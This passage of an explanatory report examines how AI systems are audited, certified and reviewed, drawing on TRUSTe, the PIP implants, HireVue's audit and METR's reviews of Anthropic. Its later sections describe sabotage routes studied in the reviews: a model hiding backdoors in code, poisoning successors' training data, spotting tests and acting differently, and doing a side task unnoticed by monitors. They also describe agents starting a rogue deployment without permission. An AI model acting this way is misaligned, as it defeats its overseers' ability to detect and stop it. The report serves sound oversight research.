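Most certified sites were trustworthy, but they were more than twice as likely as uncertified sites to be untrustworthy. The seal appeared on 0.17% of trustworthy sites and 0.38% of untrustworthy ones, so a visitor who knew nothing else about a site should have trusted it slightly less on seeing the seal.

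Complex sites might be more likely both to seek a seal and to fail an automated test. Edelman therefore repeated the analysis using only sites with forms or downloads, and controlled for traffic and domain type. The difference shrank but remained statistically significant.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of Edelman's study. It said that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It also argued that SiteAdvisor tended to err towards rating sites as untrustworthy, and that one of the four bad sites Edelman named had never been certified and was on the membership list by mistake. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

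The most important disagreement was about scope. TRUSTe certified privacy practices, and its rules did not limit how many emails a site could send or what software it could offer, so Edelman had measured things the seal did not cover. He knew this, but replied that visitors took the seal as a general sign of good business practice. TRUSTe may have applied its rules correctly in many of these cases, but visitors who trusted the seal could still end up with spyware.

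Enforcement was a problem too. Edelman reported that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none of them required a member to change anything. The US Federal Trade Commission later alleged that the company had failed more than 1,000 times between 2006 and 2013 to carry out the annual recertifications it promised. TRUSTe agreed to pay $200,000 in a settlement that the FTC (2015) made final. *Regulators say Web privacy firm Truste deceived consumers* (Los Angeles Times, 2014) reported that TRUSTe's chief executive expressed regret but called the problems isolated and said the company had conducted reviews in most cases.

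### Could the same happen with AI?

The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers address several of these failures. TRUSTe relied mainly on applicants' assessments of themselves, whereas these auditors have to gather their own evidence. They also have to return every year and look at complaints, and an accreditation body can check that they do. A careless company should find such an audit harder to pass, though it might still pass by writing good policies and preparing its staff for the interviews.

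The rules do less to prevent misunderstandings about scope. An employer who sees that a supplier is "ISO 42001 certified" may assume that its sifting tool is fair, much as visitors assumed that a site with a privacy seal was safe. If certification included testing the product, the certificate would be closer to what buyers think it means.

Edelman also suggested making certifiers liable for negligent certifications and publishing the complaints they receive. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses liability by requiring certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent. But the requirement covers only losses from breaches of a client's organisational duties and excludes product liability, so it offers little to an applicant whom the tool wrongly rejects.

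Researchers could repeat Edelman's test for AI by comparing the rates of serious incidents at certified and uncertified companies of similar size that sell similar products. They would need a measure of incidents that doesn't depend on the companies' own reports, since careful companies may report more of their incidents.

Stricter certification has drawbacks, as the second scheme in Edelman's study shows. BBBOnLine checked applicants in more detail than TRUSTe, and only 3 of its 287 certified sites in the sample (about 1%) were untrustworthy. With such small numbers, the difference from uncertified sites was not statistically significant, and among complex sites the estimate was that certified sites were more likely to be untrustworthy. The scheme was also slow, had issued only 631 certificates, and later closed to new applicants.

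Papakonstantinou and colleagues expect purchasers to solve the problem of low demand. They point to SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customer data, which became almost compulsory for many suppliers after large customers began asking for it. The same pressure creates demand for quick and easy audits. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that in March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a startup that automates compliance work, of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and the information security standard ISO 27001, and of sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without properly checking them. The allegations are unproven, but a supplier that needs a certificate to close a sale has a reason to choose the least demanding auditor unless its customers also check who issued the certificate and what it covers.

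## Can one exercise stand in for another?

A buyer who accepts a supplier's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as proof that its sifting tool works is using a governance review in place of a test. Organisations do this because they are short of time and money, and because the exercises overlap enough that the boundaries between them look artificial.

### The case for joining them up

The audit behind that certificate is both a governance review and a conformity assessment. Product certification usually includes tests, and if an impact assessment rates wrongful rejection as "unlikely" without any test results, that rating is only a guess. Under the EU AI Act, independent bodies assess some high-risk systems before they go on the market. Verma and colleagues describe this work as checking technical documents and risk management procedures, and testing the system.

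Commercial audits mix the exercises too. New York's Local Law 144 requires little more than impact ratios. But BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), on a soft-skills assessment product from Harver, includes findings on governance and risk assessment as well as disparate impact. An employer can probably learn more from that combination than from ratios alone.

Miles Brundage and his co-authors take the argument further in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They describe four ways in which an auditor of an AI company can make an abstraction error, mistaking a part for the whole:

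- The auditor examines the company's best-known product and misses an internal tool with wider permissions.
- The company keeps the same model but loosens a filter or connects the model to new software, so the tested configuration is no longer the one in use.
- Each part is safe alone, but the combination is not. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm when other software chains many of its actions together.
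- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model are not. A thief who copies the model can run it without the product's safeguards.

Their remedy is for a lead auditor to combine evidence about models and systems, computing hardware and governance. Hardware records could reveal a large training run that the company never announced. Knowing who wrote a safety document, and what incentives they had, helps the auditor decide how far to trust it. Brundage and his co-authors would like there to eventually be a standard way to combine this evidence into one structured argument about the company's risk.

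The argument is persuasive for companies that run many models at once, but less so for an employer with a single sifting tool. Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or certify products, which would gain from broader audits. The argument also doesn't show that one exercise can replace another, because its objection to judging a company by its best-known model also applies to judging a model by the company's paperwork.

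### The step that is missing

Combining the exercises is useful because each supports a different claim. The table covers every pair, using the sifting tool as the example.

| What the exercise established | What someone may conclude | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Governance review: staff followed the release procedure | The tool is safe | Evidence that the procedure catches dangerous versions |
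| Testing: the tool passed its bias test | The company manages it well | Evidence that someone would have stopped it if it had failed |
| Testing: the error rate is low | Using the tool is justified | A judgement about who bears the errors and what the alternatives are |
| Impact assessment: wrongful rejection is unlikely | The tool rarely rejects qualified people | A measurement |
| Impact assessment: recruiters will review borderline rejections | Applicants have a safeguard | Records showing that recruiters do it |
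| Governance review: a committee approved every use | Every use is acceptable | Good reasons for each approval, including what it means for the people affected |
| Testing: a laboratory found that the tool meets a standard's limit | The tool is certified | A certifier's review, decision and later checks |
| Certification: the company's management system meets ISO/IEC 42001 | The company managed this release properly | The records of this release, which the auditors may not have sampled |
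| Certification: the tool meets a product standard | It suits this employer | An assessment of this employer's jobs and applicants |

To put the first row into numbers, suppose one in ten new versions of the tool is badly biased, and the release procedure includes a check that catches 80% of the biased versions and never blocks a good one. About 2% of approved versions will be biased (0.02 out of 0.92). If the check catches only 20%, the figure is about 8% (0.08 out of 0.98). In both cases, reviewers would find that staff had followed the procedure every time. To tell the cases apart, somebody has to test the check itself, for example by submitting versions known to be biased and counting how many it stops.

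A low error rate does not by itself justify using an AI hiring tool, and more measurement cannot settle the question. Suppose 1,000 qualified people apply to a company, and 100 of them have taken a career break. Recruiters working without the tool would wrongly reject 100 applicants, including 10 with career breaks. The tool would wrongly reject only 40, but 30 of them would have career breaks. However precisely the company measures these errors, it must still decide whether 60 fewer wrongful rejections overall justify tripling the number among applicants with career breaks.

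A result from one exercise can still be weak evidence for a claim that another exercise is meant to support, and that may be enough for a low-stakes purchase. Relying on it can go badly wrong for anything that could seriously hurt people, as happened with a French maker of breast implants.

### The PIP breast implants

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold nearly a million defective silicone implants worldwide between 2001 and 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin, a French medical newspaper. European law required a "notified body", an independent certifier recognised by an EU government, to audit the company's quality system and examine the design of the implants. PIP appointed the German firm TÜV Rheinland.

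The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) records that TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin counts thirteen checks over a slightly longer period, and reports that none found a breach of the rules.

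Meanwhile, PIP was saving money by filling implants with industrial silicone. The certifier, TÜV Rheinland, says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that PIP gave the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and systematically hid any evidence of another one. It says its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, "not to test the final products". The auditors may have judged the documented process correctly, but PIP was not following that process for every implant.

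*Comparison of the Explantation Rate of Poly Implant Prothèse, Allergan, and Pérouse*, a study of implant replacements, reports that an abnormal rise in ruptures led to more frequent factory inspections. In March 2010, French inspectors exposed the fraud when they discovered the unapproved gel, and TÜV Rheinland suspended its certificates. Le Quotidien du Médecin gives an estimate of 400,000 victims. More than half of the 30,000 French recipients had their implants removed.

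Elisabeth Schmitt, one of the German recipients, got her implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had read PIP's delivery notes and invoices. The German courts asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the law required a certifier to do.

The court ruled in 2017 that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records. They did have to establish whether the manufacturer's quality system ensured that the products met the legal requirements, and whether the manufacturer was applying it. They also had to be alert to evidence that a device might not comply and, if there was any, take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. The court reasoned that otherwise the duty to withdraw an undeserved certificate would have had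 no effect.

The court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), adds that the certifier is involved to protect the device's end users. Whether those users can claim damages from a certifier that fails in its duties depends mainly on national law.

Under this ruling, a certifier must act on signs of trouble. In PIP's case, the best places to find such signs were the invoices and the implants, which the certifier had no general duty to examine. A manufacturer that hides the evidence well enough may therefore never trigger the duty to investigate.

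French courts have been harder on TÜV Rheinland. Jones Day's *French Supreme Court Clarifies Surveillance Obligations of Notified Bodies* (2019) explains a 2018 decision based on the certifier's statement that it had checked PIP's raw material records. The court held that the certifier should then have investigated further, and might have found that PIP had bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold.

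The check is simple arithmetic. Suppose a manufacturer makes 100,000 implants, each containing 300 grams of gel. It needs 30 tonnes of gel in total. If its invoices show that it bought only 5 tonnes of the approved gel, that gel could have filled fewer than 17,000 of the implants.

In May 2023 the same court confirmed that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance, but partly or wholly overturned several lower-court judgments and sent the cases to the appeal court in Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two decisions from 2024 that again allowed for the certifier's liability because it should have made unannounced visits or inspections prompted by the facts. TÜV Rheinland points out that the criminal courts found it to be a victim of PIP's fraud, but a certifier can be both deceived and careless.

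Product tests might not have exposed PIP, because a company willing to falsify its records could also have handed over good samples. TÜV Rheinland would have had to choose the implants itself, preferably without warning. An AI company could similarly deceive its reviewers by documenting one model and running a cheaper one. Invoices would help here too. If the sifting tool ranked a million applications and the model supplier's bills cover only 200,000, either another model ranked the rest or the records are wrong.

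### How results should pass from one exercise to the next

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013* (2013) responded to uneven practice among certifiers, known as notified bodies, by setting out how they should examine medical devices. It treats product assessment and quality system assessment as separate exercises that should be more closely linked. It says certifiers should test a device if they have doubts about it. If the device fails, they should investigate whether a fault in the quality system was the cause and highlight the connection in their audit report. Where a manufacturer might swap raw materials, they should compare the quantity of approved material with the quantity of finished products. It also recommends unannounced visits, but as a recommendation it created no new legal duties.

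TÜV-Verband, an association of certifiers, warns in its July 2026 statement *Medizinprodukte* that the Commission's proposed reform of medical device law would largely abolish those visits, so that many defects would surface only after a suspicion or an injury. Certifiers earn money from inspections, and the association also complains about the threat to their finances, but PIP is some reason to take its warning seriously. After the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, TÜV-Verband said the committee had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

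The Commission's principle of linking the assessments works for AI too. The impact assessment should come before the main tests, because the testers can use it to decide what to look for. If the sifting company's assessors hear from people who took time off to raise children, they can ask the testers to report separate results for applicants with career breaks. Without that request, the testers would probably use last year's applications and publish one overall error rate.

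The tests then check the assessors' assumptions. Suppose the assessors expected 50 borderline rejections a week, which two recruiters could review by hand. If the tests suggest 400, the planned safeguard won't work. The company must improve the tool, hire more reviewers, reduce the number of applications it handles or abandon the project. It should then update the impact assessment with the new figure and its decision.

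Governance reviewers can then check whether the person who approved the launch had seen the figure of 400, whether the company changed the plan before launch, and whether the recruiters are reviewing the rejections. If the tool later fails a test, the reviewers should also trace the failure to its cause, as the Commission recommends for medical devices. An engineer might have skipped a check, or the procedure might never have included one.

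A certifier can then attest to a defined part of all this, such as version 4 of the tool meeting a published error limit for warehouse jobs. An employer buying the tool could rely on that attestation and focus its own assessment on local matters, such as whether its applicants have internet access at home. CDEI suggests a similar division, in which standardised methods cover basic quality and safety problems common to many settings, and impact assessments focus on what is particular to one setting.

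Reports that build on one another need to identify the same version of the system and the same use. An impact assessment of version 3 for warehouse jobs and a test of version 4 for engineering jobs cannot be combined into an assessment of either version.

When one team reuses another's results, it can also inherit their errors. If the assessors define a "qualified" applicant as someone who resembles current staff, the testers may use that definition to calculate the error rate, the reviewers may confirm that everyone followed it, and a certifier may accept the result. The company would then have four favourable documents that all depend on one bad definition. At least one of the later teams should be free to question the criteria it receives.

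### The HireVue audit

The American company HireVue sells software for video interviews. In 2020 it hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the writer Cathy O'Neil, to audit its ready-made assessments for people at the start of their careers. According to ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), algorithms scored each candidate in eight areas, such as communication and adaptability, using recorded answers and games. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a human reviewed the rest.

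Much of this "audit" resembled an impact assessment. ORCAA asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates how the algorithm could fail and how that would affect them. It arranged their concerns in a grid, picked out the most serious and agreed with HireVue on a list of tasks.

HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for human scoring because they contained too little to analyse. An analysis prompted by the audit found that the rate differed between ethnic groups, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers, such as "I don't know." HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then began scoring such answers by algorithm, which closed the gap.

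This is how an impact assessment should lead to a measurement and then a change, but the final checks were missing. ORCAA accepted HireVue's assurances about which fixes were in place without validating them independently. ORCAA also didn't report whether the candidates with short answers fared better or worse once a human no longer scored them, and equal rates of human review do not guarantee equal treatment.

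ORCAA acknowledged that this was "not a comprehensive audit", that it had not covered the custom assessments HireVue built for individual clients, and that the use it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of the business. It had encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult case because people learn more from difficult cases. Choosing such a case is a sensible way to look for problems, but the results don't support a general claim about the company's products.

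In January 2021 HireVue (2021) announced the results and described the audited assessment as "a representative use case". ORCAA had written that "the assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". HireVue's press release replaced "The" with "[HireVue]", which made a conclusion about one group of assessments read like one about HireVue's assessments in general. In *Industry leadership*, a post on the company's blog, Zuloaga (2021) also called the assessment representative and inserted the company's name into the quotation.

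HireVue did not hide what ORCAA had examined. Its press release mentioned early-career candidates and linked to a page for requesting the report. SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, an article for human resources professionals, included a clarification that the audit was not comprehensive. But a customer who read only the announcement would have had no reason to doubt that the result applied more widely.

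The same announcement covered HireVue's decision to stop analysing candidates' faces in new assessments. HireVue had made that decision separately, and ORCAA reported that the company was still removing visual features from older models as they came up for annual review. EPIC (2021), a privacy group that had filed a complaint about HireVue with the US Federal Trade Commission, objected that the company would go on analysing speech, intonation and behaviour. The audit covered a narrower question than EPIC's complaint, though a reader could easily have taken its favourable result as an answer to that complaint.

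Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* is more critical. It says that ORCAA examined documents for one assessment without independently analysing HireVue's data or evaluating its models, and that HireVue misrepresented the audit and put the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. It suggests that under clear professional standards, the work might count as a case study or review rather than an audit.

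Brookings contrasts it with an audit of another hiring company, Pymetrics, by researchers at Northeastern University. The researchers examined seven models, some chosen at random from recent clients, along with the company's data and source code. Random selection gives some grounds for extending a finding to models that nobody examined. HireVue implied it had such grounds when it used the word "representative", but ORCAA had expressly declined to claim them.

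ORCAA's conclusion was also narrow because ORCAA had asked only whether the algorithm predicted the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, while meeting fair hiring standards. An algorithm could do this well even if those scores were poor predictors of who would be good at the job. HireVue commissioned a separate audit of its methods from Landers Workforce Science and announced in April 2021 that it met or exceeded industry standards for creating such assessments. An employer would still have needed results from its own candidates and jobs to know how well the software worked there.

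## How much does it matter who does the work and what they are allowed to see?

ORCAA and the researchers who audited Pymetrics were all outsiders, but the researchers had much deeper access. The type of exercise doesn't determine who does it or what they can see. A company can test its own system, review its own governance and assess its own impact, or bring in outsiders for any of these. Certification is the exception, because by definition a third party does it.

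### Breadth and independence

Bogen places assessments on two scales, one of which is breadth of inquiry. In "exploratory" assessments, the broadest kind, assessors look for any harm a system might cause, for example by asking jobseekers and recruiters open-ended questions about how a sifting tool could go wrong. In "structured" assessments, they work through a set list of harms. In "focused" ones, they study a single harm in depth or check a procedural requirement. In "specific" assessments, the narrowest kind, they measure one harm with one metric, as New York's auditors do when they calculate impact ratios.

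The other scale is independence. A Canadian department that fills in the questionnaire about its own system is at the low end. The 155 student investigators who searched New York employers' websites were at the high end, because no employer could tell them what to look for or publish.

But the students could see only public web pages, so they couldn't tell an employer that was breaking the law from one that the law didn't cover. The Canadian officials could see everything. This trade-off between access and independence is common. An employee can read the logs but may have a manager who wants to launch, while an outsider doesn't answer to that manager but usually can't see the logs.

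Bogen suggests judging an assessment's independence by how much the company controls which systems the assessors examine, what they may ask and whether they disclose their findings. The company could control all three even if the auditor owns no shares in it.

Specificity and independence are separate scales. An engineer who measures her own tool's error rate does specific work with little independence, and her figure may still be sound. Bogen warns against pursuing specificity at the expense of broader inquiry, because a metric can only reveal a harm that somebody thought to measure.

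### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants distinguish two levels of assurance by how much work supports the conclusion. In a "reasonable assurance" engagement, they gather enough evidence to make the risk of a wrong conclusion acceptably low, then give a positive opinion, for example that the company followed its release procedure in all material respects. In a "limited assurance" engagement, they do less work, often relying mainly on questions to staff and comparisons of figures, and state only that nothing has come to their attention to suggest that the company did not follow the procedure. Reasonable assurance is the stronger of the two, but it isn't a guarantee.

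In the earlier example, four of the sifting company's 40 updates were unapproved. An accountant who checks five updates at random has about a 57% chance of missing all four, while one who checks 25 has about a 1.5% chance. After the smaller check, the statement "nothing came to our attention" could easily be true but of little use.

More checking doesn't help if the records are incomplete. If the company left the four unapproved updates out of its release log, an accountant could check every entry and find nothing wrong.

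### Four levels for AI companies

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" (AALs) that account for this problem. At higher levels, the audit is broader and the auditors have to take less on trust.

| Level | What auditors examine | What they take on trust | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly the properties of a particular system | Much of the information the company supplies | Yes, as the best of current practice |
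| AAL-2 | Risks across the company, with more non-public information | Less of what the company tells them | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Fewer assumptions again | No |
| AAL-4 | The same full range | Nothing that could hide a materially significant deception | No |

Brundage and his co-authors recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and want AAL-2 soon for the companies closest to the state of the art.

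An AAL-4 auditor would have caught PIP's switch of silicone however well the company hid its invoices. At an AI developer, the auditor would have to confirm, without relying on the company's word, that the documented model is the one in use and that no undisclosed model is running elsewhere. Brundage and his co-authors consider the top two levels not yet technically or organisationally feasible, so any audit of a frontier developer still depends partly on the developer's honesty. They call for research and pilot audits to make those levels feasible.

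### Several exercises at one company

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does several of these exercises. It publishes results from its own model tests and holds the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate mentioned earlier, which covers how it manages AI. It also writes Risk Reports, in which it uses test results and other evidence to argue how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. These reports are closer to impact assessments than to tests, although they leave out everyday harms.

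GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research organisation, calls Anthropic's Risk Reports valuable for transparency but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting. Anthropic has therefore asked the evaluation organisation METR to review several of its risk assessments.

### The March 2026 review

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed little risk of sabotage, meaning actions the model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had considered eight ways this could happen, such as the model hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of its successors.

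METR received the full text, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. It also saw a draft of an internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible", but had two main objections. First, Anthropic relied on artificial test scenarios without analysing in depth whether the model recognised them as tests and behaved differently. Second, Anthropic's main evidence about the limits of what the model could do on its own was a small staff survey, which METR did not expect to catch worrying new abilities reliably. METR added that it was more confident because the public had already been using the model for weeks without a major incident.

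Private information changed some of METR's judgements. In one published test, Opus 4.6 was much better than earlier models at completing a suspicious side task unnoticed during ordinary work. Anthropic privately told METR that the experiment had methodological problems and that the model probably performed worse than reported. This made METR slightly less worried about the model, but slightly more suspicious that Anthropic's other experiments had undetected mistakes.

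METR also learned that an automated scan of training tasks, meant to find any that might reward power-seeking, had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic had done a basic human check of that 4%, which largely reassured METR. METR thought that publishing the five missing passages would harm Anthropic somewhat without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one could have been published with little harm.

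### The May 2026 review

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, was harsher and examined a different argument. Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model causing a catastrophe by automating research, including AI research, because the model could not easily replace even the company's entry-level researchers.

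Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy to show the model's limits, so the argument depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR obtained the questions, the most important of which was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

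That answer covers too wide a range of probabilities. Sixteen people would tick the same box whether they all thought the chance was 45% or 0.1%, and a 45% chance would hardly support the claim that the risk was very low.

Five of the 16 had initially given some other answer. Anthropic contacted those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had wrongly counted the missing response as a no. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. Contacting only people whose answers implied more risk also tends to bias the result toward less risk, because nobody would have followed up with a colleague who had underestimated the model.

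The survey's framing may have influenced answers in the same direction. The survey told employees that it would help to rule a higher level of risk in or out, and the key table asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR suggested neutral wording, more respondents and an answer option for chances below 1%.

It also found a gap in the argument, which even a perfect survey would not have closed. An AI system doesn't have to replace researchers completely to be dangerous in the way Anthropic feared. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously.

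METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It had its own tests of the model, and after months of public use there were no credible reports of Opus 4.6 substantially automating research in any dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the Risk Report's evidence.

METR, an outside reviewer, asked to see the survey questions and found a mistake in a safety claim Anthropic had published. Anthropic agreed to correct its account of the survey, so METR issued a second version of its review without that criticism.

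### Reviewing an argument and testing a model

In both reviews, METR mainly judged whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusions, whereas testing a model produces new evidence. METR had previously measured how long a software task the Claude models could complete, but not for these reviews.

A reviewer with no test results of its own could have shown that the survey was weak, but could have said much less about whether the model was dangerous. If a tester who had never seen the survey had shown that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the job, Anthropic might have kept using the same questions for stronger models. That could be worse in the long run, because a weak method does little harm while the true risk is low but a lot once the risk is high.

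This is also why "METR agreed with Anthropic" is a poor summary of the May review. A customer who read only that would think the Risk Report had passed.

### When Anthropic must bring in a reviewer

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, specifies when outside review is required. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic listed it as the latest version on a page updated on December 2.

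The company must get at least one full external review when a Risk Report meets two conditions:

- It covers a "highly capable" model. Anthropic must have concluded that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has dramatically accelerated AI progress. The second test involves a doubling of the usual pace that is plausibly due in large part to automated research.
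- It is "significantly redacted", meaning that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether to agree with its conclusions.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who appoint some of Anthropic's directors, can also request a review at any time, though that review may be private.

Reviewers need expertise in testing for dangerous capabilities, including the ways such tests can mislead. Neither the reviewing organisation nor its reviewers may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers may not have family, romantic or household ties to anyone there. The trust must approve the choice of reviewers. Reviewers see everything except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They comment on the report's information, reasoning and redactions, and may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them.

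These are good terms, but Anthropic still controls what triggers an outside review and when the review happens. People inside the company decide whether a model is highly capable, and its own officers and governing bodies decide whether the redactions are significant. As a partial safeguard, Anthropic shares the unredacted report with at least 200 employees, who could object. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report before it goes to the board. Outside reviewers may receive it up to a week after the board does and then have another 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the decision it concerns. Anthropic intends to work towards finishing the review before the board sees the report, but has not promised to do so.

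The policy also keeps the roughly yearly compliance review described earlier, which still covers procedure only.

### Eleven weeks inside

In October 2026 Anthropic went beyond what its policy required. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access" and named SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as other evaluators. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the METR team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that Anthropic could still require them to remove sensitive details.

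The first large product of this access was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for over eleven weeks, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration.

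Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions mattered. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly what is missing, but can't check the reasoning. Investors usually can't see a financial auditor's files either, but there are well-established standards for what those files should contain.

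Access also let METR compare the public and private versions of the August 2026 Risk Report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how they differed. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just under two times. It thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a speed-up of more than two times seemed plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was defensible, but readers could not tell from it how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

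METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but also judged it plausible that the models in use in mid-July had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Such judgements affect the company's duties, because a doubled pace of progress is part of the test for compulsory review. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reported that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thought the company had already met the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold. Later in November, Anthropic announced that it had activated part of the policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The rule on outside review may therefore already apply.

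### Who pays, who chooses and who opens the door

Auditors are often criticized for being paid by the company they examine. METR, which is funded by donations, has largely avoided this. It took no payment from Anthropic for the autumn assessment, although it did accept free use of the company's models. But an evaluator that needs access to frontier models still depends on the very few companies that can provide it.

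METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR found that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. Any company could have left the pilot silently partway through. METR acknowledged that it relied on strong working relationships with the companies, that this made it slower to contest redactions, and that it had sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

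It stands by its conclusions, and those omissions may each have been reasonable. Letting a company withdraw without disclosing it is harder to defend. If a fifth company had joined and left after a bad result, the report would have covered only the other four, and readers would not have known about the fifth.

The companies' control over publication has varied from one piece of work to the next.

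| METR's work in 2026 | What METR saw | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four developers | Internal models, their reasoning and other non-public information | Leave silently; remove its own non-public information; not veto the report |
| May review of Anthropic's Risk Report | Survey questions, monitoring results and an internal review | Remove sensitive information; veto the whole review |
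| Autumn assessment at Anthropic | Internal data and staff interviews over eleven weeks | Remove non-public information, but not hide that it had done so |

Anthropic made no redactions to the May review and allowed a very critical text to appear. But a veto can affect a review even if nobody uses it, because a reviewer who knows about it may soften a sentence in advance.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict of interest. Anthropic's policy rules out such relationships for its compulsory reviews, but it seems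 to cover only current ones and doesn't mention friendship.

The point about authority is the strongest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators with the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. But a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and METR has no power to delay a model. METR can publish, and Anthropic has now publicized METR's presence so much that ending it would attract attention. That gives some protection, but much less than a legal right of entry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) has since proposed that legislation on frontier AI cover auditing and embedded evaluators, which could supply the missing authority if a legislature agreed.

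Staffing may be a harder problem. Two and a half full-time people is a tiny team for a company of Anthropic's size. In the May review, METR did not look deeply into whether automated AI research would give early warning of automation in other fields, because it lacked expertise in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. Anthropic can bring in specialists for some of this, but the people who understand frontier models best mostly work for the companies that build them. A strict ban on past ties would make reviewers more independent, but fewer people would qualify.

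### Proposed remedies

*Frontier AI Auditing* suggests requiring auditors to disclose their financial relationships with AI companies, and requiring people who move between auditing and industry to wait before starting the new role. It also suggests standard terms of engagement, which would make it harder for a company to shop around for a favourable auditor. Whatever X's reasons were for replacing FTI with BDO, the change shows why someone might want such terms. Brundage and his co-authors also want urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

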